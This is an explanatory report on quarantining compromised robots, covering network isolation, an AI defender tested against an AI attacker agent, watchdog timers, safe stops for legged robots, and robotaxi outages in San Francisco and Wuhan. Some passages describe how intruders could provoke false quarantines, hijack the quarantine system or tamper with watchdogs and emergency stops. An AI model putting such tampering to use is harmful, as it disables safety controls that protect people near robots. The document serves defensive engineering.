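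A microsegmentation rule could quarantine a robot by blocking all traffic except stop commands coming in and position reports going out to the controller, provided that the network device could tell a stop command from other traffic. As when someone disconnects a robot by hand, the system should send a stop command before it applies the rule.

The system also depends on a cloud service. A warehouse that has disconnected from the internet might no longer be able to quarantine robots automatically, so operators should test the two measures together.

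### An AI defender on a humanoid and a lawn mower

Software on the robot can respond to attacks that never cross the building's network. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) evaluated the Robot Immune System, a product that combines a firewall and security logs with an AI agent that detects and blocks intrusions. Another AI agent attacked a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawn mower, first without the product installed and then with it.

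| Result | Humanoid | Lawn mower |
|---|---|---|
| Attack objectives achieved without the product | 79% | 75% |
| Attack objectives achieved with the product | 14% | 8% |
| Time to flag the intrusion | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| State afterwards | Still operating | Halted safely |

On the humanoid, the defender flagged a suspicious Bluetooth setup message and replaced the encryption keys. On the mower, it closed an exposed debugging service, isolated one messaging link and restored the virtual boundary that keeps the mower in its area. These responses are much narrower than a block-all rule. The mower's halt also makes sense because it can stop almost anywhere on a lawn with little risk.

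Mayoral-Vilches is the paper's only author and works at Alias Robotics, which makes the product. The paper argues that EU product-security rules should move towards continuous defence by AI agents, a change that would help the company sell its product. A March 2026 study of consumer robots in the *Cybersecurity AI* series, also led by Mayoral-Vilches, acknowledges European Innovation Council funding for a project called "RIS", the product's initials.

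The results are promising but hard to assess. The caption to the response timelines calls the defender's actions and timings "illustrative", but also says they come from controlled evaluations. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind the percentages or a false-alarm rate. An outside group could estimate the false-alarm rate by running both robots for a month of ordinary work and counting how often the defender interrupts them.

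Defence is also harder when the machine has to keep working. Mayoral-Vilches cites 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders on computer systems. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep services available and prevent every intrusion to succeed, their lead was no longer statistically significant.

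### Switching off functions in steps

An earlier project reduced a robot's functions gradually instead of cutting all communication. Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System*, designed a monitor for social robots, which work around people. It checks the messages between the robot's programs against a set of rules and raises the alert level when they match signs of an attack. Each level corresponds to an operating mode:

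| Mode | What the robot loses |
|---|---|
| Default | Nothing |
| Alert | Camera images and access to a high-security area |
| Compromised | Also laser scans, 3D sensor data and movement commands |
| Halt | Also the remaining motion and position data |

The monitor can move to a stricter mode by itself. It can also return from alert to default, but only a person can move it from compromised or halt to a less strict mode. This stops an intruder from ending a serious response by going quiet for a while.

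The researchers tried the modes on Tiago, a wheeled robot carrying a laptop that planned its route. Twelve seconds into one trial, they signalled an intrusion. The robot entered alert mode, stopped sending camera images and planned a new route around the high-security area. It switched to compromised mode at 40 seconds, back to alert at 47 and back to default at 70. It then took the shortest route home, through the area it had avoided.

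Like Raval and colleagues, Martín and colleagues simulated the detector, so the trial shows only that the robot can change modes correctly. The advantage of their approach is that a false alarm causes little disruption. A robot in alert mode loses its camera images and takes a longer route, but it can still finish its job.

The robot has to enforce these modes on itself, so they are no safer from an intruder than a firewall rule on the robot. Operators could use these gentler modes when the evidence is weak, and block the robot's network access from outside the robot once the evidence is strong.

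### Deciding which parts a robot can lose

*A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (Giaretta, 2026) sets out rules for when a robot can continue with some of its devices compromised. Each device gets a rating for every current task and every goal that protects the robot's body, such as avoiding collisions. The rating is 0 if the device doesn't matter, 1 if it is important and 2 if it is required.

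An intrusion detector also gives each device a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A device counts as compromised if its score is above a threshold, which in Giaretta's examples is 0.4 for required devices and 0.8 for the others. The letter S stands for the set of all compromised devices. The robot then applies three tests:

- **Disruption:** δ(S) = 1 if S contains no required device.
- **Degradation:** γ(S) = 1 if the robot's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is high enough. In the examples, the minimum is 0.75, or 0.85 if S contains a required device.
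- **Mitigation:** μ(S) = 1 if the robot can isolate or replace some group of compromised devices, M, so that those left over, written S \ M, pass both of the other tests.

If δ(S) and γ(S) are both 1, the robot carries on. If either is 0 but μ(S) is 1, it isolates or replaces the devices in M and then carries on. If μ(S) is 0, it must go to a safe state or halt.

Giaretta applies this to a robot with eight cameras and four arms. The robot can lose two spare cameras and a spare arm and keep working. If the attack also disables the one required camera, the robot isolates it and gives its role to a healthy camera.

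Most robots have fewer spares. Suppose a robot has one lidar, one camera, one arm and one radio. It has already received an order to fetch a box, so it needs the radio only for new orders. The camera can replace the lidar if the robot drives slowly.

| Device | Required for | Threshold | Suspicion score | Compromised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Avoiding collisions | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Camera | Nothing while the lidar works | 0.8 | 0.3 | No |
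| Arm | Fetching the box | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| Radio | Nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |

Here S = {lidar, radio}. The lidar is required, so δ(S) = 0 and the robot can't continue as it is. If it isolates the lidar and uses the camera instead, M = {lidar} and S \ M = {radio}. The radio isn't required, so the robot then passes the disruption test. If performance without the radio is 0.8, the robot also passes the degradation test, so μ(S) = 1 and it can fetch the box.

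Small changes to the example lead to a different answer:

- If the camera's score were 0.6, it would count as healthy while it was only a backup. Once it replaced the lidar, it would become a required device with a threshold of 0.4, and the robot would have to halt.
- If the arm's score were 0.5, the robot would also have to halt, because it has no other arm. In practice, it might be able to give up the job and drive to a parking spot with the arm switched off.
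- If the designer made obeying a remote stop one of the robot's goals, the radio would become a required device. With no second radio, the robot would have to halt as soon as the radio's score passed 0.4. This is probably the best setting for a robot that works near people and is hard to reach.

The framework can also overestimate performance. Its calculation treats an isolated device as no longer compromised, so the 0.8 reflects the loss of the radio but not of the lidar. Driving slowly by camera might reduce the real figure to 0.6, which would fail the test. A designer should score the robot as it would run after the change.

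If the radio were the only compromised device, the framework would take no action and let the robot continue. That is reasonable if the radio has stopped working, but a hijacked radio may still deliver an intruder's commands, so the robot should isolate the radio even though it can do the job without it.

Giaretta has not yet tested the framework on a real robot. The framework assumes that the robot can isolate a part before its next control cycle, which may be a fraction of a second away. It also needs hardware that can separate the parts. If the intruder controls the computer that processes both the lidar and the camera, switching between them won't help.

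### False alarms

Giaretta's lower threshold for required devices should catch attacks on them earlier, but it also makes false alarms more likely for the parts the robot most needs. The framework doesn't yet account for such errors.

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* therefore advises operators to compare the number of false positives with how often real problems occur. Suppose a detector checks each of 60 robots once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks. In a day, it would make 86,400 checks and raise about nine false alarms. If the fleet has one real intrusion a year, it would have more than 3,000 false quarantines for each real one. At 15 minutes per inspection, staff would spend more than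 two hours a day inspecting healthy robots.

Waiting for three alarms in a row may not prevent false quarantines, because one cause can produce many alarms. A patch of poor Wi-Fi, for example, can last for minutes and affect every robot in the same aisle. Three false alarms in a row would occur once in a trillion times only if the errors were independent. Gonzales and colleagues argue that wireless conditions vary so much in normal use that fixed alarm limits either raise many false alarms or miss subtle attacks.

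The researchers tested a check that depends less on signal quality. The controller slightly varies the time between commands in a random pattern, and the robot checks whether the pattern is intact. A device that intercepts and alters the commands disturbs the timing. They report that the check caught all the tampering, which ordinary measures of delay had missed. It uses the last 250 commands, about five seconds' worth, so a robot might follow some forged commands before the alarm.

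Evidence from office networks also supports looking at a run of alerts instead of reacting to each one. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) found many false alerts during normal operation, but the overall pattern was clearly different during attacks.

A detector can also flag unusual work as an attack. CISA advises that a system that learns normal behaviour should observe every operating mode before anyone relies on it. If a warehouse trains its detector only in March, the system may quarantine robots on the first busy day in December.

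### Attacks that provoke a quarantine

An attacker who knows what triggers a quarantine can use it to disable healthy robots, for example by sending suspicious traffic that appears to come from them. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, an older guide to intrusion prevention, warns that blocking addresses based on traffic without an established connection, such as UDP, invites this attack. The sender's address on such traffic is easy to forge. The warning applies to many robots because ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, sends its messages over UDP by default.

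Digital signatures make messages much harder to forge. Gonzales and colleagues also fitted their robot with a security chip that proves its identity when it starts, which added about 0.3 seconds to start-up. This helps keep impostor robots out of the fleet, but the chip doesn't check each later message.

An intruder could also take over the quarantine system itself. In the TurtleBot study's test, the script cut off all the robots by changing their labels. In a warehouse, someone with the script's credentials could stop all work this way without attacking any robot.

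A limit on automatic quarantines would reduce the damage. The software might isolate up to three of 60 robots in an hour, then alert a person and tell the rest to stop. A fast-spreading attack would also reach this limit, and stopping the fleet would be sensible then too. The remaining robots would stay connected while staff worked out what was happening, although any that an intruder already controlled might ignore the command.

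### What to leave to a person

The government guides mostly favour human control. CISA warns that aggressive isolation can cause safety incidents, and says plans should name staff who are authorised in advance to disconnect systems. It suggests that limited separation, which it calls "soft segmentation", may be a better first step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

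But a person may be too slow. If the night supervisor takes ten minutes to respond, an attack that doubles the number of compromised robots every 30 seconds will already have taken over the whole fleet. The graduated isolation plans for industrial sites have the same weakness, because people trigger each step.

A reasonable compromise is to automate the responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. Software could slow a wheeled robot, turn off its camera feed and block its messages to other robots, while leaving the stop command and position reports working. A person would decide whether to cut the remaining links or isolate the whole fleet. Operators could allow more automation where robots work behind fences and a mistaken stop only causes a delay.

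A person should also approve a robot's return to the fleet. In the TurtleBot study, a robot rejoined as soon as its label changed to "no", so an intruder who could edit the label could release the robot. Martín and colleagues allow only a person to lower the higher alert levels, which is safer as long as that person checks the robot and not just the label.

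## Bringing a legged robot to a safe state before cutting its link

A wheeled robot can usually brake and stay where it is, so staff or quarantine software can send a stop command and cut the link a moment later. But a legged robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright. If it loses motor power mid-step, it can fall, perhaps onto someone below it on a staircase.

The February 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* advises putting a four-legged robot into a controlled degraded mode before full isolation, where conditions permit. This takes time, which an intruder who controls the robot can use to do harm.

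### Why an abrupt stop can cause a fall

A walking quadruped corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. While one leg is in the air, the other feet support the body over a smaller area, so the robot tips more easily. An emergency stop on stairs may halt the motors while a leg is raised.

A legged robot can be more dangerous falling than walking. By the survey's figures, a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries 225 joules, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. If the same robot fell down a staircase two metres high, it would release up to 981 joules. The survey also cites research in which robots hit the ground about three times as fast in uncontrolled falls as in controlled descents. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the uncontrolled impacts carried roughly nine times the energy.

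Cutting a legged robot's link does not always stop its motors. If the robot's own computer places the feet and the operator only chooses the direction, the robot can keep standing without the link. If an outside computer times the steps, even a delay can disrupt them. The survey warns that a 50-millisecond delay can make a quadruped miss a step on stairs, but it also cites a control method that tolerated delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Operators need to find out before an incident how their own robot responds to a delayed or lost link.

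They also need to know what each stop button does. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot drops if its motors suddenly lose power, so the company's *E-Stop Service* offers a gentler option in which Spot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off. Changing the service's configuration while Spot is walking removes its registered controllers, and the robot reacts as if one of them had ordered an immediate power cut.

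The RBQ, another quadruped, has two emergency stops. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the button on the rear of the body puts the joints into "high damping". The legs then resist movement but don't respond to commands, and the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app works from a distance, but it is more likely to cause a fall because it cuts power to all the motors. The legs don't lock afterwards, so the robot can still slide or roll on stairs.

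### The four-part playbook

For a suspected compromise, the survey sets out a minimum playbook with four parts:

- Isolate the affected network segment or communication path.
- Preserve logs with synchronized timestamps.
- Have the operator move the robot into a safe or degraded mode.
- Call in engineering and security staff to analyse the incident.

The list puts isolation first, but it can't be a fixed order of action because the same passage recommends a degraded mode before full isolation. Each team has to write its own order. The survey's examples of degraded modes are slowing down and steadying the robot on its feet, a supervised retreat, and a safe posture. A robot on a level floor can sit, but one halfway up a staircase may be safer walking a few more steps to the landing.

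The timestamps matter because, by the survey's estimate, an attack can make a moving quadruped unstable within 100 to 500 milliseconds. If the robot's and router's clocks differ by half a second, the logs could show the fall before the command that caused it.

The survey also recommends rehearsing the playbook, first as a discussion and then in controlled field tests. A field test should time how long the robot takes to sit down on level ground, sit down on a slope, and leave a staircase. Without those times, an operator can't tell a slow robot from one that isn't carrying out the command.

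There is little direct evidence for this advice. The survey classes only about 15 of its 130 sources as peer-reviewed work validated on quadrupeds, and it presents no trial of the playbook. It rates methods for keeping a legged robot stable during an attack at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, where level 7 is ready for field use. It estimates that research on better methods will take three to five years. Those methods would match the response to the robot's movement, such as widening the stance from a trot or bracing on three legs from a walk, and would work without the operator, whose channel the intruder may control. Until then, most operators will have to rely on the ordinary "sit" command.

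### The case for cutting at once

Each second of delay leaves a possible intruder in control of the robot. If the robot takes four seconds to sit, the intruder could instead use that time to move it six metres at 1.5 metres a second, send out more camera images or attack nearby robots. The survey estimates that the 2025 Bluetooth attack on Unitree robots could be attempted once every two to ten seconds in favourable conditions.

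A compromised robot may also ignore the order to sit, or the intruder could let it sit and then tell it to stand up again.

Cutting the link by hand won't stop the fastest attacks either. An intruder who is ready to topple the robot can do so in half a second, before most operators can find the right button. Cutting the link quickly helps more against slower harms, such as leaking data or steering the robot towards someone.

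A deadline limits the risk of ordering the robot to sit before cutting its link. Suppose the robot normally sits down in three seconds. The operator orders it to sit, watches the robot instead of its telemetry, and cuts the link when it is down or after four seconds, whichever comes first. A quarantine rule that would block the controller also has to wait until then.

The deadline should depend on who is nearby. If the robot is walking towards someone on a level floor, an immediate motor stop is probably best, since a fall there will mostly damage the robot. If it is on a staircase with people below, the operator should try to get it to a landing first, unless it is already not following commands. If nobody is in reach, there is usually time to try the controlled stop.

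### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer lets a robot respond by itself when it loses its link. It works in five steps:

1. The operator's controller sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, such as every tenth of a second.
2. The watchdog checks that the message is new and comes from the right controller.
3. A valid heartbeat resets the timer to zero.
4. If the timer reaches its limit, the watchdog starts a set response, such as standing still.
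5. The response stays in force until a person resets it, even if the heartbeats return.

Spot carries out the second step with a challenge. The robot sends the controller a binary number, and the next heartbeat must return it with every digit flipped, so 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. The challenge catches a frozen program or a replay of old messages, but anyone can flip digits, so the robot needs a separate way to check the sender's identity.

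A robot can also respond to a lost link in stages. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which Spot records the event after 10 seconds without a message, starts an automatic return after 15, turns off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. This suits a robot that has wandered out of radio range, but not one that staff have isolated on purpose, because the robot would only record the loss during the first 15 seconds and then start walking. The service also offers a controlled stop followed by motor shutdown, which is a better choice for an incident.

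Owners have to set this up in advance. Since software version 3.3, Spot can run without the networked stop service, so cutting its network no longer guarantees that its motors will turn off.

The watchdog should run on hardware that the suspect software can't change. Otherwise an intruder could lengthen the time limit, delete the response or supply false heartbeats. Programs connected to Spot can add or remove its Keepalive settings at any time, so an intruder with the same access could presumably remove them too. Even the main controller in Spot's stop service can be given a time limit of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours), which would make the watchdog useless. But Boston Dynamics verifies that controller's communications in firmware, below the level of ordinary programs.

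Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a wheeled robot with a more separate emergency unit, which monitors messages from the robot's built-in computer. If the messages stop, the unit halts the motor drivers and keeps the emergency stop engaged. A physical switch can be set to block software commands from changing that state, in which case an intruder would have to physically reach the robot to release the stop.

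This unit detects a crashed computer, but an intruder who controls the computer can keep sending the heartbeat messages. To guard against that, the heartbeat must come from the operator and either bypass the main computer or carry a digital signature that the main computer can't forge.

A separate watchdog can easily cut a legged robot's power, but sitting the robot down requires the leg-control software, which the intruder may have altered. Damping is a useful compromise because the motor drivers could apply it without planning any steps. The watchdog could first send the main computer a sit command, check the body's height with its own sensor, and switch the legs to damping if the robot isn't down in time.

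### Choosing the timeout

A shorter timeout stops the robot sooner but causes more false stops. Suppose a robot walks at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It keeps walking at full speed until the timeout ends, then needs v²/2a, or 0.75 metres, to stop. After the last heartbeat, it travels a total of 1.5 metres with a 0.5-second timeout and 3.75 metres with a 2-second timeout.

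Suppose the controller sends ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the radio loses 5% of them independently. A false stop after n misses requires one heartbeat to arrive and the next n to be lost, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ. For two misses, the probability is 0.002375, which gives about 85 false stops an hour.

| Misses before stopping | Timeout | Distance to standstill | False stops |
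|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 1.05 m | About 85 an hour |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 1.20 m | About 4 an hour |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 1.35 m | One in about 5 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 1.50 m | One in about 94 hours |
| 20 | 2 s | 3.75 m | Practically none |

Waiting for five misses instead of two adds 45 centimetres of travel and makes false stops 8,000 times rarer. Waiting for 20 adds more than two metres for little further benefit, unless the losses come in bursts. For example, a robot that loses contact for a second every hour as it passes behind a steel tank will stop each time under the five-miss rule, but not under the 20-miss rule.

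Slow equipment can cause false stops too. SEW-Eurodrive's *RobotMonitor/MOVI-C® CONTROLLER communication breaks off repeatedly (timeout)* describes operator panels that were too slow for the default 1.5-second limit, so the robots made emergency stops. The company found that 4 seconds worked. A 4-second limit may be acceptable for a machine on a fixed base, but with it the walking robot in the example would travel 6.75 metres.

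Drone software avoids much of this trade-off by using two timers. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a guide to an open-source autopilot, says the first timeout must be short because the drone keeps following the pilot's last stick position until the timeout ends. While the second timer runs, the drone holds its position, which gives the link a chance to recover before the drone returns or lands.

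A legged robot could do the same on level ground. It might stop and stand after 0.5 seconds, sit after 5 seconds, and turn off its motors only once it is down. A brief radio dropout would then cause a short pause instead of a fall.

### What other machines do when they lose their link

The right response depends on whether the machine can safely stay where it is.

| Machine | Usual response | Can it safely stay still? |
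|---|---|---|
| Multi-rotor drone | Hover, return home or land | Only while the battery lasts |
| Deep-space probe | Enter safe mode and try to restore contact | Yes, if it has power and a safe temperature; it keeps coasting |
| Industrial arm | Brake and hold its position | Usually, unless it is trapping someone |
| Wheeled robot | Stop, or return home | Usually, though a vehicle may block traffic |
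| Quadruped | Stand or sit on level ground; leave the stairs first if possible | Yes on level ground; on stairs, only while it can balance |

DJI gives its drones the three options in the table. Waiting times vary with the type of link. COEX's *Failsafe configuration* recommends waiting 0.5 seconds after a drone loses the pilot's radio. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* has a default wait of 60 seconds after the aircraft loses its telemetry link, and the aircraft then flies to its landing site. A longer wait is reasonable for an aircraft following a stored route, because it isn't repeating a pilot's last command.

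Spacecraft can wait much longer. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the command-loss timer on Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe. Each command from Earth reset the timer, usually to several days. If it reached zero, Cassini would enter safe mode, turning off equipment it didn't need and stopping its current sequence of commands. It would then wait 15 hours for a new command. If none came, it would swap parts of its radio system, waiting five to seven hours between attempts, and eventually switch to its spare main computer. It would repeat the whole cycle until a command arrived.

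These long waits were possible because Cassini could keep itself safe. It had to remain safe for two weeks after a fault, according to Morgan's *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (2011). The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the usual goal of fault protection as a "safe, commandable state".

A robot that may be compromised should enter a safe state, but it should not try to restore its command link. Morgan notes that designers of this kind of fault protection don't usually have to guard against sabotage. Cassini would treat silence as a radio failure and try everything to restore contact. A robot designed this way would switch to its spare radio soon after staff isolated it, and might reconnect the intruder.

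Industrial arms react fastest to a lost connection. An arm from Franka Robotics should receive a command every millisecond. If one is missing, the arm extrapolates its current motion, and after 20 missed commands in a row it stops. Flexiv's *Loss of Connection* describes an arm that slows to a stop and holds its position. Staff can reconnect it without touching it, but the controlling program has to switch it back into an active mode before work resumes.

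According to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, a wheeled robot running its open-source software can either hold its position or return home. Holding is usually better in an incident, because a robot with a false position or altered software may go to the wrong place.

A quadruped can't rely on one fixed response, because the safe choice changes as it walks. If it can't recognise stairs and respond differently there, its operators may want to keep it off them when nobody is close enough to help.

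### An emergency stop that works without the robot's computer

An independent physical stop acts on the motors or their power supply without going through the main computer. It works even after staff have cut the network or if the robot fails to sit when commanded. An operator who has such a stop can therefore first try the gentler method of commanding the robot to sit.

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains the three types of stop that an international standard defines for machines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops it but leaves the power on.

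The emergency button on Universal Robots' arms triggers a category 1 stop, according to the company's *Safety Functions Table*. If someone cuts a wire in the emergency-stop circuit, the arm makes a category 0 stop, according to *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. Damage to the circuit therefore stops the arm instead of disabling the button.

A category 0 stop makes a quadruped drop to the ground. A category 2 stop lets it keep its balance, but leaves its motors powered and run by software that an intruder may control. A category 1 stop suits it best, provided that separate hardware cuts the power or applies damping if the robot hasn't sat down by a deadline.

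The location of the button also matters, because pressing one on the body means approaching a robot that may still be moving. Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground and more on slopes, and to approach only from a safe direction. A wireless stop with its own radio removes the need to approach. The two-legged robot Kangaroo has both types, and either one powers down all its motors. Its *Emergency Halt Procedure* tells users to secure the robot with a crane or other support first, which is practical in a laboratory but not for a robot walking freely.

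Designers also have to decide what the robot does if the wireless stop loses contact. On a robot described in University of Hertfordshire Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a disconnected wireless stop triggers the emergency stop. This is sensible for a wheeled robot, but on a legged robot whose emergency stop cuts the power, it would let anyone with a radio jammer knock the robot over. If the robot ignored the lost contact, the same jammer would disable the stop. A better design would make the robot sit when contact is lost and cut the power only when someone presses the button.

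Releasing the stop can be dangerous as well. The Robot House instructions warn that a robot may still have its old navigation goal and set off towards it at once. Staff should clear people and obstacles from the area and restart the navigation software if they are unsure. After a suspected intrusion, they should leave the stop engaged until someone has checked the robot's software, because the intruder may have set the stored goal.

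## Robotaxi fleets that lost remote support in San Francisco and Wuhan

An operator can watch one legged robot sit down before cutting its link, but a company with hundreds of driverless taxis can't watch them all. Two outages suggest what might happen if such a company cut off its whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, during a power failure in San Francisco, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, waited at dark traffic lights for remote help. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan.

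In San Francisco, remote support was mainly short of people to answer the cars' requests. In Wuhan, the cars may have lost contact with Baidu's servers, but the company has not published a cause. Neither outage was a deliberate isolation, and nobody has produced evidence of an intruder in either.

### How a Waymo car asks for help

A Waymo car drives itself and contacts a remote assistance agent only when it meets something ambiguous. The agent looks at the scene and sends advice, which the car can use or reject, but the agent can't steer the car. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

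When a traffic light is dark, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it also asks an agent to verify that it is safe to go, which Waymo calls a confirmation check. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car waits at the junction until an agent deals with the request, which normally takes seconds. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

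### The backlog in San Francisco

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars kept operating through the outage for about five hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for remote confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed down, so some cars stayed at junctions with dark traffic lights and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

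The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). That is about eight per car, or 11 a minute if spread evenly over 11 hours. At that rate, 70 free agents could have answered a check at every crossing, even if each answer took six minutes. So the checks must have bunched together in the early evening, or too few agents were available, or the queue worked badly. Waymo hasn't published the number of checks, so nobody outside the company can tell which. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have.

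A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose agents can answer 60 requests a minute and 70 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. A waiting car sends no more requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it may block other cars. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have had to free them in a particular order.

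Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had first withheld the number as a trade secret. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in about 60 cases. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it probably overstates how many stops dark traffic signals caused, but it doesn't show how long each car blocked the road.

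### Whether the mobile network failed

The power failure also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote agents. An article carried by LightSource said that a Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm this. But the spokesperson said only that some cars had "sought additional context", which is equally consistent with a working link.

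In its account to the regulator, Waymo blamed the surge in requests and didn't mention the mobile network. Many cars must have had a working link, because agents kept answering requests and the company told the fleet by radio to pull over and park. Some cars may still have lost their signal in places, but Waymo has released no connection records that would show whether they did.

A car with no link might have behaved better than one waiting in the queue. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A car waiting for a slow answer still has its link, so it may not start that response. A time limit on the answer, as well as on the connection, would fix this.

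### The effect on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service but still had to get its cars off the road.

Three of the incidents affected the fire department directly:

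- A Waymo car was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation, and they had to move it before more crews could get in.
- A stationary car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a building fire in Chinatown.

Robotaxis also blocked buses and trams in seven incidents, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because staff were too busy to write reports. It also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout. Emergency dispatchers took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

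Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it spent on hold. According to Mass Transit (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about the car blocking the fire engine.

### The city's hearing and Waymo's changes

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for its slow responses to both the hotline and the cars. City officials and the company agreed that first responders were moving too many disabled cars, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved on the day of the surge, while the city had documented at least four.

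According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had not stopped sooner because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations rather than cancel trips at once, and because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic. Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo also declined to commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" alerts directly into its software. A California law required operators, by 1 July 2026, to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

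Waymo had already made two technical changes. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests to check dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region don't need to send these requests, according to a Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026). This should prevent a repeat of the December backlog. But the cars learn about the blackout from a message, so a fleet that the company had isolated before the blackout would not receive it.

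Isolation would remove remote assistance, so cars would get stuck wherever they couldn't proceed without it. Suppose each car needs assistance once every two hours on average. If a company cut off 800 moving cars and let them continue their trips, about 65 would be stuck within ten minutes, roughly the number that people had to retrieve during the whole San Francisco blackout.

### What happened in Wuhan

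According to Spooky (2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*), Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March of Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road and unable to move. Gioino (2026) reports that some were on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

Passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. He says in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that customer service didn't answer his calls. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

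Some passengers reached support far more easily than others. One told Chinese media that his car turned a corner and stopped, and that its screen showed a message promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The agent mentioned a network fault, and he got out and walked away. Another passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to the Chinese news site iFeng.

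Early on 1 April, the police gave a "system failure" as their preliminary explanation. They said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, Reuters reported. Wang describes videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, also mentions several rear-end collisions, but nobody has published a count.

### The missing explanation and the regulators' response

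Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a failed connection between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The July iFeng article states the failed connection as fact but names no source. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily suggested instead that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check. The messages to passengers support the connection theory, but "network issue" could mean the mobile network, a data centre or a failed program. Lu's experience suggests that at least one car could still move once support had responded.

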